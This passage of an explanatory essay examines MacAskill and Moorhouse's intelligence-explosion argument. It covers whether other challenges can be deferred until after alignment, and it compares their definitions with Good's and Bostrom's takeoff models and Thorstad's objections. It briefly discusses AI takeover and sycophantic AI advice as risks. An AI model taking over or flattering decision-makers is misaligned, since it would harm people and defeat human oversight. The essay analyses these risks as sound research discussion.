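2. If superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over, and the other challenges won't matter.
3. If superintelligence is aligned, we can use it to solve the other challenges.
4. So we should work on alignment now and leave everything else until later.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left for AI to solve later. They see little point in spending heavily on human researchers' search for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better. They also expect nanotechnology and technology for reshaping human preferences to come late, so they see limited value in preparing for them now beyond having a few experts.

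Some readers think MacAskill and Moorhouse should have conceded more. In the forum comments on their paper, Greg Colbourn argues that nobody has shown that aligning superintelligence is even possible, that takeover is about 90% likely, and that the only real solution is a global moratorium. Moorhouse replies that a high risk of takeover makes other work less valuable but not worthless. Someone who puts the risk at 60% should value work on the other challenges about 0.4 times as much as someone who puts it at 1%, because that work would matter in 40% of futures instead of 99%.

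MacAskill's later numbers strengthen the reply. Suppose the chance of takeover is 90%, a takeover is worth nothing, and a future without one is 10% as good as it could be. Eliminating the risk of takeover would add 9% of the value of the best future (90% × 10%). Perfecting the futures in which humans keep control would add the same amount (10% × 90%), so the two problems are equally large even with Colbourn's estimate.

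This reasoning doesn't account for which problem people can do more to solve, and MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his own view. It also depends on the pessimistic 10%. Someone who thinks a future without a takeover would be nearly as good as possible should agree with Colbourn.

The claim that the other challenges arise only after superintelligence is the easiest to dispute. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the risk that people will use weaker AI to seize a country arises even earlier than the risk of AI takeover, since AI can take over more easily with help from people who already have power. AI may also become good at persuasion before anyone can use it to protect public debate.

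The opportunity to deal with a challenge may come before the challenge itself. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant agreement had lasted nearly 60 years. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, so those in office when an intelligence explosion begins may still be in charge as it unfolds.

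Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing that whoever does will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country with a 20% chance of winning everything would prefer a guaranteed 20% share. This assumes that the first fifth of the world's resources is worth more to it than the last, since both options give it 20% on average. If value grew with the square root of resources, the guaranteed share would be worth 45% as much as everything, and the gamble only 20%. A regime that valued each additional galaxy equally would not have this reason to sign. After the race, the winner has no incentive to share, so the deal also needs some way to bind the winner.

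*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues for such deals, against the common view that people should delay any lasting agreement until they have had time to reflect. Forethought's newsletter summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, suggests safeguards such as a cap on the share of future resources that anyone can stake. These deals are in tension with another of MacAskill's proposals, in the Forethought essay on improving the future, that major new laws and institutions should expire unless renewed. If a power-sharing deal expired after the race, the winner could decline to renew it.

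Finally, people might not act on an aligned superintelligence's advice, even when it would solve a problem. Researchers have known for decades that several voting methods are better than letting each voter pick only one option, but hardly any major institution has adopted them, because changing the voting method changes who has power. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to work now on getting good AI advice to decision-makers early, making it less sycophantic, and giving more people access to it.

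AI welfare is a harder case, because progress is difficult today and later AI might make it easy. In *Is AI welfare work puntable?*, Delaney still thinks waiting is probably wrong, because an early takeover could lock in values before anyone has settled the question, or some groups might start colonising space without considering AI welfare. Delaney also expects AI companies to become less receptive to welfare measures as AI grows more valuable and the measures cost them more.

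### How long is "before superintelligence"?

How much people can defer depends on how capable AI must be before they call it superintelligence. One person might use the word for AI that can do as much research as all human researchers, and another only for AI that matches all eight billion humans. AI would take about two years to get from the first level to the second at 25-fold yearly growth, and a little over four at MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative fivefold rate. If technology advanced ten times faster than usual during those years, it would make between 20 and 40 years of ordinary progress. Many of the challenges on the list could arise in that time.

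This is a problem for the sceptic, because lowering the bar for superintelligence makes it more plausible that most challenges arise after superintelligence, but less plausible that superintelligence can solve them. The deferral argument is most convincing if we picture a low bar when asking what comes first and a high one when asking what AI could do about those challenges.

The reply about early challenges depends on how high the bar for superintelligence is set. With a low bar, superintelligence could come soon after AGI, and there may be only a short period in which AI can distort public debate but can't yet help to repair it. A human takeover remains a danger wherever the bar is set, because people could seize power before superintelligence exists if the bar is high, or use superintelligence to seize it if the bar is low. Alignment would not prevent that use of superintelligence if the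 AI is aligned with the people seizing power.

Rivals have to make a deal before it is clear who will win, and that deadline is the same however we define superintelligence. With a low bar, the deadline might come after the first superintelligence, which could then help draft the deal, but the rivals would still have to sign in time. The replies that institutions are slow and that people may ignore advice also hold under either definition, because they depend on how people behave. A low bar makes the slowness of institutions more pressing, since treaty negotiations that take five years have to start earlier if superintelligence is only three years away.

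## How the definitions differ from Good's and Bostrom's

MacAskill and Moorhouse took the phrase "intelligence explosion" from Good, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to popularise "superintelligence". The three accounts differ on what starts the explosion. For Good, it starts with a machine already far above human level. For Bostrom, it starts with AI at roughly human level, and superintelligence is the result. For MacAskill and Moorhouse, it can start with a large number of AIs that are only as good as human researchers, and AI doesn't have to improve itself.

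### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. He thought someone would probably build it before the end of the twentieth century, most likely out of vast artificial neural circuitry.

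Good's definition is stronger than his argument requires. A machine that far surpassed people at designing machines but not at writing poetry would not be ultraintelligent, yet it could start the same intelligence explosion.

One gap in Good's argument is that he compares the machine with one person at a time, but companies with thousands of employees build today's leading AI. A machine could outperform each employee and still be unable to improve on what they made together. Running thousands of copies might solve this, but a population of machines would then be doing the work, which is closer to MacAskill and Moorhouse's picture than to Good's.

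The more serious gap is that "better" could mean only slightly better. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 50% more capable, the successor designs one that is 25% more capable than itself, and the percentage gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on the last, but none reaches 2.4 times the ability of the first.

### Bostrom's superintelligence

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including science, wisdom and social skills. It doesn't matter whether the intellect is conscious or what it runs on, so a network of computers could qualify. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community, even though they can do things that no individual can, because they aren't intellects and are worse than a single brain at many things. For example,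 nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) similarly defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". But it also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, one of which uses a broader definition of "intellect".

- A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can, but orders of magnitude faster. At 10,000 times human speed, a simulated brain could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.
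- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains.
- A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Its lead over people is at least as large as people's lead over chimpanzees or elephants.

The collective form comes closest to what MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* explains that this form is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel. Bostrom illustrates it with MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology but a million times our population. If one Newton or Einstein arises per ten billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. Bostrom counts MegaEarth as a collective superintelligence, but says that increasing our own population by 50% would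 not create one.

The two accounts can be roughly compared. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative growth rate, AI research effort would reach a million times today's human research effort about eight and a half years after parity. At their 25-fold rate, it would take a little over four years. So if a collective superintelligence has to be as large as MegaEarth, their intelligence explosion could run for most of a decade before producing one. Bostrom doesn't say it has to be that large, so a smaller population might be enough, but the AIs would have to be good at much more than research.

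Bostrom also uses the term *strong superintelligence* for intelligence vastly greater than the combined intellect of present-day humanity. It is the nearest equivalent to the later stages of MacAskill and Moorhouse's illustration, in which AI overtakes everyone alive and keeps growing.

### Bostrom's model of a takeoff

In an essay also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) describes an intelligence explosion as a machine creating a smarter version of itself, which improves itself further, with each cycle faster than the last. Radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or even hours. The 2014 book gives an equation for the process:

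rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much effort a unit of improvement takes. People supply nearly all the effort at first, but beyond the *crossover* point, most of it comes from the AI.

What happens then depends on recalcitrance. Let I be the AI's intelligence, and suppose its design effort is proportional to I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom instead assumes that recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, so that smarter systems are easier to improve. If people and AI contribute equally at the crossover, where I = 1, and human effort then stays fixed, the equation becomes:

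dI/dt = k × I × (1 + I)

Bostrom supposes that human effort alone would double intelligence every 18 months, which fixes k. Reaching any level I then takes 18 × log₂(2I ÷ (1 + I)) months. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad (2024) gives nearly identical figures for Bostrom's model in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Intelligence can't actually become infinite, so the model has to fail at some point, but it shows how abrupt Bostrom thinks the change could be.

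Bostrom calls a takeoff "fast" if it lasts minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it lasts months or years, and he argues that a takeoff is highly likely to be one or the other. The intelligence explosion that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would probably count as moderate.

### The software feedback loop

MacAskill and Moorhouse's software feedback loop is a version of Good's recursion, but their main claim doesn't depend on it. Unlike Good, they also ask how large each improvement has to be. Progress can be rapid and sustained only if each doubling of research input at least doubles software performance, over many doublings. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation achieves only a 1.5-fold gain, progress is already slowing down.

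Most inventions fail this test. When Xerox released the first successful plain-paper photocopier in 1959, its own staff could work a little faster, which presumably helped them develop the next photocopier, but this did not lead to runaway improvement in photocopiers.

Technology as a whole fails the test too. In the growth equation that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for the economy, doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by only about 24%. Software seems much easier to improve. They cite estimates from several kinds of software in which doubling research effort generally more than doubled performance or efficiency. From this they estimate a roughly even chance that the loop would make AI progress accelerate.

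The estimates are above the threshold, which may make that sound low, but they describe past research, mostly by humans, and can't show that returns would stay high over many further doublings. The loop would also have to end eventually. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people, and they think the limit is well beyond human efficiency. If the loop works, they expect it to increase effective training compute by another factor of a million within a decade.

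The software loop is one of three that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill discuss in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). A software intelligence explosion uses only this loop. In an AI-technology explosion, AI also designs better chips, and in a full-stack explosion it also helps to build more of them. The hardware loops are slower, because building a factory takes longer than changing code, but they could keep progress accelerating when software alone would not.

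All three types involve AI improving AI, so MacAskill uses "intelligence explosion" more narrowly in that essay than in the paper with Moorhouse, which also counts growth without a self-sustaining loop. Good's argument covers better software and better chip designs, but it doesn't obviously cover more factories, since a second copy of a machine isn't a better machine. Bostrom's model also covers extra hardware. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on takeoff, mentions that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware.

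### Four test cases

The table applies the three accounts to four imaginary cases. An asterisk marks a verdict that depends on interpretation.

| Case | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Good | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten million AIs, none better than a good human researcher | Explosion, if AI research effort keeps growing* | No ultraintelligent machine, no explosion* | No superintelligence, no explosion yet* |
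| Growth from hardware and human-made algorithms alone | Explosion | No explosion | Superintelligence possible, but no explosion* |
| A software loop whose inventions wait on slow experiments | Explosion, perhaps without a technology explosion | Explosion* | Explosion* |
| AI superhuman only in mathematics | No explosion* | No ultraintelligent machine, no explosion* | No superintelligence, no explosion |

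Ten million AIs would roughly match today's human research workforce. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's illustration, this is an early stage of the explosion, though their concluding description mentions models surpassing the smartest humans, which none of these AIs has done. By Good's definition, there is no ultraintelligent machine at this stage unless we treat the whole population as one machine. Bostrom's 1998 definition would presumably exclude the AIs, as it does the scientific community. Under his 2014 definition, they could in principle form a collective superintelligence, but doubling the world's research workforce would be far smaller in scale than MegaEarth.

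If each AI ran 10,000 times faster than a person, each would meet Bostrom's definition of a speed superintelligence, even if it never had an idea beyond the reach of a good human researcher. MacAskill and Moorhouse could describe the same speedup as an increase from ten million researchers to roughly a hundred billion.

In the second case, people design every new system, so Good's explosion never begins, however capable the systems become. Bostrom's 2009 description also requires self-improvement. But the equation in the book applies whether people or AI supply the effort, so AI could become superintelligent before the crossover. Whether to call that an explosion is mostly a matter of taste. The case is rather artificial, because AI that capable would surely do some AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse's slower future makes more sense if AI does contribute but the returns are too low for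 progress to accelerate.

In the third case, AI quickly makes itself far smarter than anyone, but its new drugs still need years of trials. This is an intelligence explosion under all three definitions, because none of them requires the AI's inventions to reach the world quickly. Only MacAskill and Moorhouse have a separate term, "technology explosion", for what might be missing. If the slow experiments were instead training runs that the AI needs to improve itself, there might be no intelligence explosion under Good's or Bostrom's definition. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be high.

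An AI that was superhuman only in mathematics would not be superintelligent by Good's or Bostrom's definition, since both require breadth, and it would not be AGI by MacAskill and Moorhouse's. Good's argument could still apply if designing better AI turned out to be mostly mathematics, because the recursive improvement he describes depends only on the ability to design AI. Narrow AI can also contribute a great deal to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, produced in one year what would have taken experimental methods 80 years. Several such systems in different fields could speed up technological progress considerably, even if none were generally intelligent.

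### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may approach the human level. The objection is to what comes next in Good's and Bostrom's arguments, a long period of accelerating growth that leaves AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
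2. Good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
3. One bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work in an algorithm becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the algorithm runs only ten times faster.
4. Energy, money and the laws of physics all set limits.
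5. Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go and protein folding, exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains.

Thorstad also points out that rapid growth often stops. A famous 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if hyperbolic growth continued.

These reasons undermine Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They also make the falling recalcitrance Bostrom expects look poorly supported. *Superintelligence 6* similarly argues that the easy gains he expects from unused hardware and data are one-off and have probably already happened. If so, the case for a fast takeoff depends on a huge increase in effort.

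Progress can accelerate despite diminishing returns, even as each improvement gets harder, if better AI increases research effort fast enough to compensate. MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubling condition is a test of whether it does.

Thorstad's example of Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, shows the difference. Bostrom assumed that roughly constant effort had produced such gains. Thorstad correctly objects that research effort had to rise 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and concludes that recalcitrance was increasing. But doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip about three million-fold. The number added each year rose by the same factor, so the research effort per added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. Each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of the transistor count, while the doubling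 condition requires only one.

Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on the fifth reason, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. Thorstad finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years because their circuits had 33 million times as many transistors. This doubt is fair, but the evidence from games is weaker than it looks. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. It is hard to say whether the rating or the odds is the better measure of intelligence, and until someone settles this, it isn't clear what would count as accelerating intelligence.

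None of this shows that a software loop would work, because Moore's law is about hardware and people were doing the research. A broader reply to Thorstad uses economic models by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in which growth accelerates even if doubling the inputs an economy can accumulate, such as machines and AI workers, raises output by only about 60%. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that this result requires "a few mammoth assumptions", including that the spread of new knowledge can fully make up for diminishing returns to those inputs. A roughly even chance that the software loop would work seems reasonable, but someone who shares Thorstad's standard of evidence would give it a lower chance.

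The objection has much less force against the claim that AI would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario for that decade has no software feedback loop, and its growth rate never accelerates. Their equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The fifth reason mostly doesn't apply, because a thousand times as much hardware can run a thousand times as many AI researchers, even if it can't make any of them a thousand times smarter. Thorstad recognises that weaker economic claims are a separate matter, and calls them highly contentious but worth serious consideration.

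Two of Thorstad's reasons still apply. After allowing for slow experiments, MacAskill and Moorhouse need AI research effort to grow about 10,000-fold in ten years, or 2.5-fold a year. They conservatively project fivefold growth a year, so growth could slow and still reach that total, but limits on energy or chip production could end it too early. Bottlenecks are a bigger worry. An AI workforce of any size might spend most of the decade waiting for experiments, whether or not anyone builds the machine Good described.
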